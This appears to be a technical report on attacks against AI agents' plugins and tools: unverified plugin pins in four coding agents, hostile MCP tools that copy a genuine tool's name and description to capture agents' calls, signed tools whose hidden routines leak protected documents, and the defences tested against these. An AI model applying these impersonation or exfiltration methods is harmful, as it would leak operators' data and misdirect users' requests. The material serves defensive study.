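An attacker could probably have reached far fewer people than AIR's claim of millions of vulnerable agents suggests. AIR notes that a marketplace can block the main version of the attack by accepting plugins only from hosts that reject branch names shaped like commit identifiers, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins hosted on GitHub were therefore already protected from that version. AIR's figure seems to count everyone who uses the four agents, whether or not they had a plugin from another host.

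A marketplace that accepts only GitHub repositories would still leave Gemini CLI exposed, because GitHub's rule does not block the other kind of name. It would also exclude hosts that the agents officially support. A dependable fix has to be in the agent, because the agent turns the pin into files.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected. But its evidence is stronger than most vendors' counts because others can check the mechanism. The best confirmation is an entry in OpenAI's public changelog for Codex 0.146.0 about verifying the commits of Git plugins. AIR built working attacks to demonstrate the flaw. It is unknown whether criminals used the flaw before the fixes.

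#### Where the four agents stand

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | None in the release notes, though Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | An entry in OpenAI's list of changes |
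| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix | No relevant entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

The notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, and none concerns pins. For the three months before AIR published, a user who relies on release notes to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry. Keeping a fix quiet can protect users while other companies work on theirs, but the day after AIR's announcement, neither Anthropic nor the other three companies had issued an advisory.

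The flaw had no CVE number at that point either, so a company that checked its SBOMs against the public CVE list would have received no warning about an old version of Claude Code.

Copilot's position is the least satisfactory. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by changes in branches, but AIR found that protection missing. In November, GitHub gave companies a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, hooks and MCP servers only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting lets an administrator control where components come from, but it also makes more of them depend on plugin pins. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Copilot now makes the comparison.

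Users of Claude Code and Codex should install the fixed versions or later ones. A company that uses Copilot or still runs Gemini CLI can copy each reviewed plugin into a repository that only its own staff can change, and install it from there. An outside author cannot then add a misleading branch. The company has to copy updates, which it should already be reviewing.

The same omission in four separate products suggests that ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. If the repository used in a test serves the pinned commit, the agent installs the right files whether or not it checks them against the pin. A useful test supplies files that don't match the pin and confirms that the installer rejects them.

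## Experiments on telling one tool from another

A client can check a tool against a pin only if somebody approved the tool earlier. An agent that has just found two tools for the same job has no pin for either. Its model chooses between them by reading their definitions, which are written by the tools' own providers.

Providers have a commercial reason to exploit this, even if they mean no harm. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that repeatedly rewriting a tool's name and description raised how often agents chose it over equally capable rivals from about 20% to as much as 81%. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that agents gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. When a tool's stated limit was too small for the job, one model still picked it 16% of the time, and 51% of the time when its description was full of praise.

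### One honest server and one hostile server

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested whether an attacker can get requests meant for another provider in this way. The attacker only runs a second server that the same client uses, without breaking into anything.

The honest server offered a tool named data_fetch_and_store, which takes a dataset's identifier and a destination. The hostile server also offered one tool, and the researchers varied three parts of its definition:

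- The name was either identical to the honest tool's or unrelated to the task.
- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or rewritten to add claims such as "officially verified".
- The input format either accepted the same arguments as the honest tool or asked for unrelated ones.

This gives twelve combinations. The researchers tested five models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max. They ran each model on each combination 50 times, with ten wordings of the same request and five runs per wording. Half the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

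The violation rate is the share of trials in which the client called the hostile tool. The clarification rate is the share in which it asked the user or declined to choose. In the remaining trials, it called the honest tool. Each table cell gives the violation rate and then the clarification rate, in percent.

| Name | Description | Inputs | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
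| Unrelated | Copied | Match | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Claims approval | Match | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Same | Unrelated | Differ | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same | Unrelated | Match | 12 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Same | Copied | Differ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same | Copied | Match | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
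| Same | Claims approval | Differ | 4 / 0 | 0 / 24 | 2 / 52 | 18 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Same | Claims approval | Match | 96 / 0 | 26 / 74 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

In the four combinations missing from the table, every model called the honest tool every time. All four had an unrelated name and at least one other part that didn't fit the task.

### Why several fields have to match

Copying only the name led to just one hostile call in 250 trials. When the name and description were both copied, changing the input format from unrelated to matching raised the average violation rate from 0% to 78%. This is likely because the model has to fill in the arguments, and a tool whose inputs are unrelated to datasets can't do the job. A mismatch in the name, description or input format gives the model a reason to prefer the honest tool.

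When a hostile tool has a copied name, a copied description and matching inputs, a model guessing at random would call it about half the time. Three models called it in all 50 trials, which suggests that something other than the definitions determined their choice, possibly the order of the list. In *Advertising to Agents*, the first of two identical listings had a share about 72 points higher, although Claude favoured the second. Anbiaee and colleagues don't report the order they used, so the 100% figures could fall sharply if the client reversed it. Even then, an operator would have no reason to feel safer, because a tool's position in a list doesn't show who runs it.

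A client that blocks duplicate names would still miss some attacks. When the hostile tool had an unrelated name, matching inputs and a description that claimed official approval, DeepSeek V3 chose it in half of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. These rates depend on the wording. When the researchers tried five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4's average rate rose from 4% to 25%, though its rate was zero for one of them.

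The effect of offering more hostile tools differed by model. When the hostile tools had the same name, matching inputs and an unrelated description, going from one to ten raised Qwen3.7 Max's violation rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28% to 0%. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can work, but it covers only one task, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

### When the model asks the user

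Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious of the five models. When the hostile tool was a full copy, it asked the user in 94% of trials and called the hostile tool in 6%. Asking is much better than silently calling the wrong tool, but the model still can't distinguish the two providers. If its question lists two tools with the same name and description, the user has no better basis for choosing than the model had.

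The host could help by showing the command or web address it uses to reach each server. Anbiaee and colleagues counted the questions but did not test how people would answer them.

They also measured stability, the share of consecutive runs of the same wording in which the client called the same provider's tool both times. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 against the full copy because it called the hostile tool every time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0. Stability therefore doesn't show that a model is choosing the correct tool, and a client that pinned its model's first choice would keep using the attacker's tool if the model had chosen it.

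### Names bound to verified publishers

Package registries have had a similar problem for years. *ConfuGuard* (2025) uses the term package confusion for attempts to persuade engineers to install a malicious package, typically by giving it a name close to a legitimate package's. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives examples of easily confused names, such as colour-string and color-string, nmap-python and python-nmap, or bzip and bz2file.

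Those attackers need a similar name because a package registry allows only one package per name. In MCP, tool names need to be unique only within one server, so an attacker can use the exact name. Honest developers also choose the same names by accident. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers and found 775 tools with name collisions. The most common name, "search", appeared on 32 servers.

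Clients handle duplicate tool names differently. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error, while Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each name. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends a prefix that identifies the server. The client can use this prefix to send a call to the right server, but can't use it to verify the provider if the prefix comes from the server's self-reported name.

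A registry can supply a better prefix by checking who publishes under it. In the Model Context Protocol's official registry, which is still in preview, only somebody logged in to the GitHub account alice can publish io.github.alice/weather-server. To publish a name that starts with com.example, a person must prove control of example.com through a DNS record or a file on the website. Only an organisation's owners, not its ordinary members, can publish under its GitHub name.

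These names belong to servers, so the host would have to attach the verified server name to each tool and confirm that it is connected to the server in the registry entry. The host could then drop a copy of `data_fetch_and_store` from an unapproved provider before the model sees it. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend binding tools to providers, but did not test a client that does so.

Verified names don't prevent all confusion. *ConfuGuard* finds attacks in registries with hierarchical names too, and an attacker can register a domain that looks like example.com and pass verification as its real owner. A user who asks an agent to fetch a dataset may also not say whose tool to use, so the operator needs a rule about which providers may handle the company's data. If the agent is choosing among unfamiliar providers, a verified name lets people look up, allow or block a provider, but doesn't give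 them a reason to trust it.

### Recognising a tool by its answers

A provider with a verified name can still change the program behind its tool. ProbeID, the system whose developers re-tested published tools for eleven weeks, tries to detect such changes by comparing answers.

1. When the operator admits a tool, ProbeID generates valid test inputs from its input format and records the answers.
2. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a standard order.
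3. When the agent needs the tool later, ProbeID secretly picks some of the recorded inputs and sends them to every candidate.
4. It scores how far each new answer is from the recorded one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages the scores for each candidate.
5. It selects the candidate with the lowest average. If even that candidate is too far from the recording, or the runner-up is almost as close, it selects none.

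If a converter returns five fields and one is wrong, the distance for that answer is 0.2. When there is only one candidate, ProbeID checks only whether its average distance is low enough.

ProbeID works only if the recording already exists. It can find a known tool among copies or detect that somebody has replaced it, but it can't help an agent judge a tool that nobody has admitted before. For that first choice, the agent still has to rely on definitions and verified names.

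#### How many test inputs it needs

Chen and colleagues prove that ProbeID's lowest-average rule picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

- m is the number of test inputs sent to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry, and k is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- δ is the chance of error that the operator will accept.
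- γ, the margin, is the least by which a wrong tool's expected distance from the recording exceeds the right tool's.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that a candidate's measured average differs from its true average by γ/2 or more. For each candidate, that chance is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). If every difference is smaller than γ/2, the right tool still has the lowest measured average. Adding this bound over all n + k candidates and requiring the total to be below δ gives the formula.

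If γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, then 2/γ² is 8, and nine candidates require more than 8 × ln 360 ≈ 47.1 test inputs, so 48. With 81 candidates, the minimum is 65, because 8 × ln 3,240 ≈ 64.7. An attacker who floods the registry with copies, raising the number of candidates from 9 to 81, therefore adds only 17 test inputs. But each input goes to every candidate, so the number of calls rises from 432 to 5,265.

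Subtle changes increase the number of inputs needed far more than extra candidates do. With γ = 0.1, ProbeID needs 1,178 inputs for nine candidates. The proof also requires that the right tool be among the candidates, that ProbeID draw its inputs at random, and that one test not affect the answer to the next.

#### Copied descriptions

Chen and colleagues built a test from recorded responses of real web services. They made impostor tools by changing values in the genuine responses or removing a field, and left the descriptions unchanged. With eight impostors and at most 12 test inputs, ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Three methods that read only the descriptions each scored 11.1%, the same as guessing among nine candidates. In all 20 of ProbeID's misses, an impostor matched the genuine tool on every test input.

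Checking whether answers were identical did equally well, so the result supports looking at answers more than it supports ProbeID's particular scoring. ProbeID also had to choose in this version of the test. With cautious thresholds modelled on the proof, it chose in only 69 of the same 450 cases, though it was right each time. The guarantee is of little use with only twelve inputs.

#### Altered tools in a working agent

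A more realistic test used 16 tasks from an existing benchmark, in which an agent calls servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with an altered one that had the same name and definitions. They repeated every call on the genuine server to find wrong answers, and counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one.

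Without a check, 15 of the 16 tasks were tainted. With ProbeID using up to 512 test inputs per tool, the number fell to 9. Three repetitions gave the same counts, and ProbeID never rejected a genuine server. The table compares this setting with ones that involve less testing.

| Comparison | Test inputs per check | Wrong answers the agent received | Tainted tasks, of 16 | Test calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
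| None | 0 | 93 | 15 | 0 |
| Graded distance | 32 | 35 | 13 | 8,398 |
| Graded distance | 512 | 20 | 9 | 126,428 |
| Exact match | 32 | 22 | 8 | 8,412 |

Exact matching did about as well with a fifteenth of the calls, because graded scoring assigns a smaller distance to small changes. The altered density converter had an average distance of 0.177 under graded scoring and 0.883 under exact matching. With 32 inputs, ProbeID accepts any distance up to about 0.24 to allow for chance, so the graded version accepted the altered converter. With 512 inputs, the limit falls to 0.06.

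The benchmark's own success rate was 100% with and without the altered servers, so an operator who checked only whether her agent finished its work would not have noticed a difference.

Two altered tools passed every check, however many inputs ProbeID used. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent has already stored by name on the server. ProbeID's test inputs used invented names, so the genuine and altered servers both replied that no such matrix existed. The other tool, convert_batch, takes a list of conversions. ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none included a conversion that the attacker had changed. All 20 wrong answers that survived the strictest graded check came from these two tools. Somebody who knew the tools could have written better test inputs by hand, for example by storing a matrix first.

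### What a matching answer can hide

ProbeID has the same weakness as trust on first use. If the tool was already malicious when the operator recorded its answers, ProbeID will accept the malicious version and may reject a benign replacement. The operator also has to record the answers again after many legitimate updates. In a separate study of 38 tools, rewording the error messages changed the answers of 16, and ProbeID rejected all 16.

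The same study also tested altered tools that gave wrong answers to only one input in twenty. These passed for 14 of 22 local tools, even with 512 test inputs. Chen and colleagues later added a stricter rule that caught them, but it also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer. Tools whose answers naturally vary are even harder to check. On the most variable weather tool, an impostor that altered every answer passed every time under the original graded rule, because the allowance for normal variation exceeded the greatest possible distance.

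An impostor that answers 90% of inputs honestly has about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing a test of 16 random inputs, but an attacker who knows the inputs in advance can make it pass every one. In the agent tests, ProbeID sent its whole set of recorded inputs at every check, so an attacker who logged the requests to a hostile server would soon have known them. The attacker might not even need the log if the server could detect that a burst of odd requests was a test.

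ProbeID cannot detect harm that leaves a tool's answers unchanged. The postmark-mcp package sent its developer a copy of every email, and ProbeID would have accepted it if its reply to the agent stayed the same. Such a tool is also awkward to test, because each test input sends a real email unless the provider offers a practice mode. To test tools that write data, Chen and colleagues used copies they could reset. An operator can do this with a local server but rarely with somebody else's remote one. ProbeID is therefore best suited to tools that only return information, such as calculators and converters. For a tool that sends messages or spends money, the operator has more to gain from checking who provides it and limiting what it can access.

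## Experiments on signed tools that leak data

A tool can leak an operator's data even after she has checked who provides it, pinned the exact release and limited what it can reach, if the publisher is hostile or somebody has taken over the publisher's account.

The best-known precedent in ordinary software is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. From 2022, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually won the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes emails, sent from addresses that were probably fake, that pressed Collin to give up more control. Releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, published in early 2024, contained a backdoor that affected remote logins over SSH. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both releases.

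A signature check would have accepted these releases. On the Fedora Linux developers' mailing list, Persson pointed out that Fedora's XZ package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, and that the key had apparently signed older releases too. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time; a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. One line of the attack was in the release files but not in the public repository, so provenance linking the two could have exposed it. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files.

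### A salary sheet inside an invoice request

In November 2026 Aun and colleagues tested the same problem in agents' tools. Their signed document reader sends scanned pages to an outside text-recognition service, ocr.example. A host usually keeps a local MCP server running for a whole session, so one process receives every document.

1. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet, which the operator's policy labels as personnel data. A hidden routine keeps a copy in memory.
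2. Later, the agent asks the tool to read an invoice, which ocr.example may see.
3. The hidden routine adds the salary sheet to the invoice request.

The signature is valid and the destination is on the approved list. The tool's reply carries the invoice's label, so a check of source labels also passes.

Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence released in May 2026, controls which files a tool may open, which programs it may start and which destinations it may contact. Its stronger configurations enforce these limits with small programs in the Linux kernel. Aun and colleagues wrote strict policies for it and ran a session of six calls, in which the agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to ocr.example and posted a summary of a press release. The kernel programs blocked every attempt to connect to an unlisted server, but the hidden routine still leaked two protected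 items in all three trials, under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations.

Three trials are few, but more would probably add little because the attack is a fixed program. The result shows a limit of MCPGuard's design, which restricts where a tool may send data but isn't meant to control which data it sends.

### Results by defence

A larger test used 51 attack cases on five servers that handle documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail. Some attacks waited for several calls before acting, some reacted to a marker in a document, and one came from a compromised dependency. The researchers ran each case three times, for a total of 153 runs per defence.

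| Defence | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus source labels | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| The researchers' method, weakened to one copy per call | 9 | 5.9% |
| The researchers' full method | 0 | 0% |

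The 33.3% in the third row is for the researchers' own version of this kind of confinement, not MCPGuard. Source labels helped in only six runs, in which the agent itself had forwarded private data. They stopped none of the leaks that the tools caused. A fresh process clears the tool's memory, but a single call can still contain two documents that different parties are allowed to see.

With only a signature and a pinned key, nothing leaked in 39 of the runs, so the full method could have prevented at most 114 leaks. To detect leaks, the researchers planted a random string in each protected item and searched everything the test servers received for it, including in several common encodings. An attack that used a different encoding could have gone undetected.

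The same researchers wrote the attacks and the defence, so the percentages don't estimate how well these defences would work against real attackers. A second set of attacks, which a language model wrote to the researchers' specifications, gave a similar result. A list of approved destinations stopped all 71 attacks that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved destination. The full method stopped all 91 attacks.

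### One copy for each set of permitted data

The full method, germline execution, withholds from the code any data that the destination is not allowed to receive, rather than trying to recognise malicious code. Suppose the agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice and supplies the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but ocr.example is allowed to receive only the invoice.

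1. When the operator installs the tool, the host verifies its signature and starts it in a confined process called the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. When a call arrives, a trusted program called the broker reads the documents' labels and the destinations that the tool has declared. It works out that it needs one copy of the germline for ocr.example and another for the agent.
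3. The first copy receives the invoice and an empty file in place of the salary sheet. The broker sends this copy's request to ocr.example, records the request and the reply, and then deletes the copy.
4. The second copy receives both documents. If it tries to contact ocr.example, the broker doesn't deliver the request but compares it with the first copy's. If they match, it returns the recorded reply. If they differ, it records the mismatch and returns a placeholder.
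5. The agent receives the second copy's result, labelled as containing both kinds of data, and the broker deletes this copy too.

The hidden routine still runs in both copies, but it has no salary sheet to add in the first and can't reach ocr.example in the second. The attack across several calls also fails, because the copy that read the salary sheet no longer exists when the invoice arrives.

The broker must decide which copies to make before any copy runs. Making the copy for ocr.example only if the copy with both documents tries to contact ocr.example could save work, but it would let the hidden routine use the salary sheet to decide whether ocr.example receives a request at all, which reveals one bit per call. In a test, a malicious tool leaked a 64-bit secret in 64 calls when the broker used this shortcut, and leaked nothing when the broker chose the copies in advance.

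### What it costs

Calls that needed one copy took 10–49 milliseconds, up to 47 milliseconds more than calls to a tool that stays running. Restarting the tool for each call took 2 to 28 times as long as making a copy. One call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, but 31 of the 33 calls in the harmless test session needed only one. Four official MCP servers gave the same results as usual in 780 calls, which typically took 39–110 milliseconds on a small cloud machine. These delays are unlikely to matter much because an agent spends seconds waiting for its model.

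Setting the policy is the harder work, because somebody has to label the data and decide what data each destination may receive. A tool that keeps notes or a login in its own memory also loses them after every call, unless its developer changes it to store them through the broker.

### What the proof assumes

Aun and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that a request to a destination can't depend on data the destination isn't allowed to see, whatever the tool's code does.

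- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, and the timing of its requests doesn't count as communication.
- The germline has never held user data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the operator's labels are all correct.
- File names and the arguments of a call are public, and secrets arrive only as labelled items.
- A destination's reply may contain anything that the destination is allowed to see, and the broker labels it accordingly.

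The fourth assumption may be the hardest to meet with a real agent. Models often write private details directly into a tool's arguments, such as a patient's name in a search query, and the broker would pass these details to every copy. The host would first have to move them into labelled items.

The proof covers only data disclosure. A tool can still return wrong answers or send a harmful command to a permitted service, such as one to delete files. The method probably would not have stopped postmark-mcp from secretly copying emails to an extra recipient, because the mail service was allowed to see each email and the recipient's address revealed no other secret.

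An operator also can't copy a remote server's process, so the broker treats every reply from a remote tool as if it may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive. This stopped a hostile remote tool from leaking data, but it blocked all three of a benign tool's attempted public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one of the three.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

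An operator could instead look for the hidden code before installing anything. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare a skill's description with its contents. They use a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading project files, sending web requests and transmitting passwords. If D is the set of capabilities that the skill's description declares and A is the set found in its code and instructions, then

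undeclared capabilities = A − D

unused declarations = D − A

Ordinary programs analyse the code, and a language model reads the descriptions and instructions. The model has to quote the text behind each capability it reports, and the system discards any claim whose quotation doesn't appear in the skill.

One skill for editing presentations declared only that it reads, writes and lists files. One line of its 38-kilobyte script decoded a hidden command that tried every 30 seconds to give an outsider control of the computer. The code analysis found that the skill could also decode text and run it as code, two capabilities it had not declared. Claude Opus 4.6 still classified the skill as safe despite this evidence, but a fixed rule about disguised code overrode that verdict.

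Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw marketplace and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to careless documentation or unclear causes, and 18.9% to hostile intent. It rated 8.8% of the skills malicious, far above the 1.9% that Snyk confirmed across several marketplaces. Nobody checked the classifier's judgments of intent by hand.

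Checks of the capabilities themselves gave mixed results. Two people examined 150 mismatches and upheld between 88% and 98% of the 122 on which both reached a clear answer. Two language models not used in the original analysis upheld only 61% of the capability claims in a separate sample.

The researchers also tested whether the method can identify malicious skills. They generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills in the test themselves, using published methods. The table counts false alarms only among the harmless skills collected alongside the real malicious ones.

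| Method | Real malicious skills caught, of 44 | Artificial ones caught, of 360 | False alarms, of 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rule-based scanner | 17 | 123 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading each skill once | 14 | 264 | 2 |
| Comparison of declared and actual capabilities | 28 | 347 | 10 |

The overall F1 score of 0.949 comes mostly from the artificial skills. The method caught only 64% of the real skills, twice as many as the same model caught without the comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it caught 86%, but 44 skills are too few to rank the models reliably.

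Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work in a large marketplace. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, the method would catch about 64 and wrongly flag about 240 harmless ones, so only about one alert in five would be correct. The alerts are useful for choosing which skills a person should read, but a marketplace that removed every flagged skill would punish many honest developers.

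The comparison would probably also miss a skill that worked like the signed document reader. A text-recognition skill openly reads documents and sends them over the network, and the hidden routine needs no other capability. The analysis doesn't record where data goes, so it can't distinguish the skill's own service from an attacker's server. It also depends on finding the code, and in a separate test by Aun and colleagues, a static scan flagged only one of their 52 malicious releases after they had disguised the code.

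### Tracing and recalling a bad release

Isolation protects the operator even when nobody has noticed that a publisher is hostile, but for the same reason it may not help anyone find out. Germline execution recorded mismatched requests in only 12 of the 153 attack runs, and most of the leaks it prevented left no such record. The operator could keep using a malicious tool for months while exposed to harms that the method doesn't cover.

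When the broker records a mismatch, it can rerun the tool with and without the private document to see whether the document caused the difference. The evidence includes the release's digest, so anyone with the same release and the document can repeat the test. A marketplace could then withdraw that release, and operators could search their lockfiles and records for its digest. Without a digest, a warning could identify the tool only by its name and a version number that the provider chose.

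Signatures also help narrow down which releases to recall. After the XZ attack, Larhzu could state that any release he had signed was his own work, so users knew which releases to suspect, though they still had to know which ones they had installed. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP component and its version, logging each tool call with its arguments, and running sensitive servers in containers to limit damage.

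Provenance can also make isolation harder to evade. Aun and colleagues' system lowers its trust in a release that repeatedly sends mismatched requests, and eventually suspends it. Each update starts with a clean record, so a hostile publisher could escape suspension by releasing a new version. The operator could attach the record to the publisher's signing key rather than to each release. Switching keys wouldn't help the publisher, because the host has pinned the old one.
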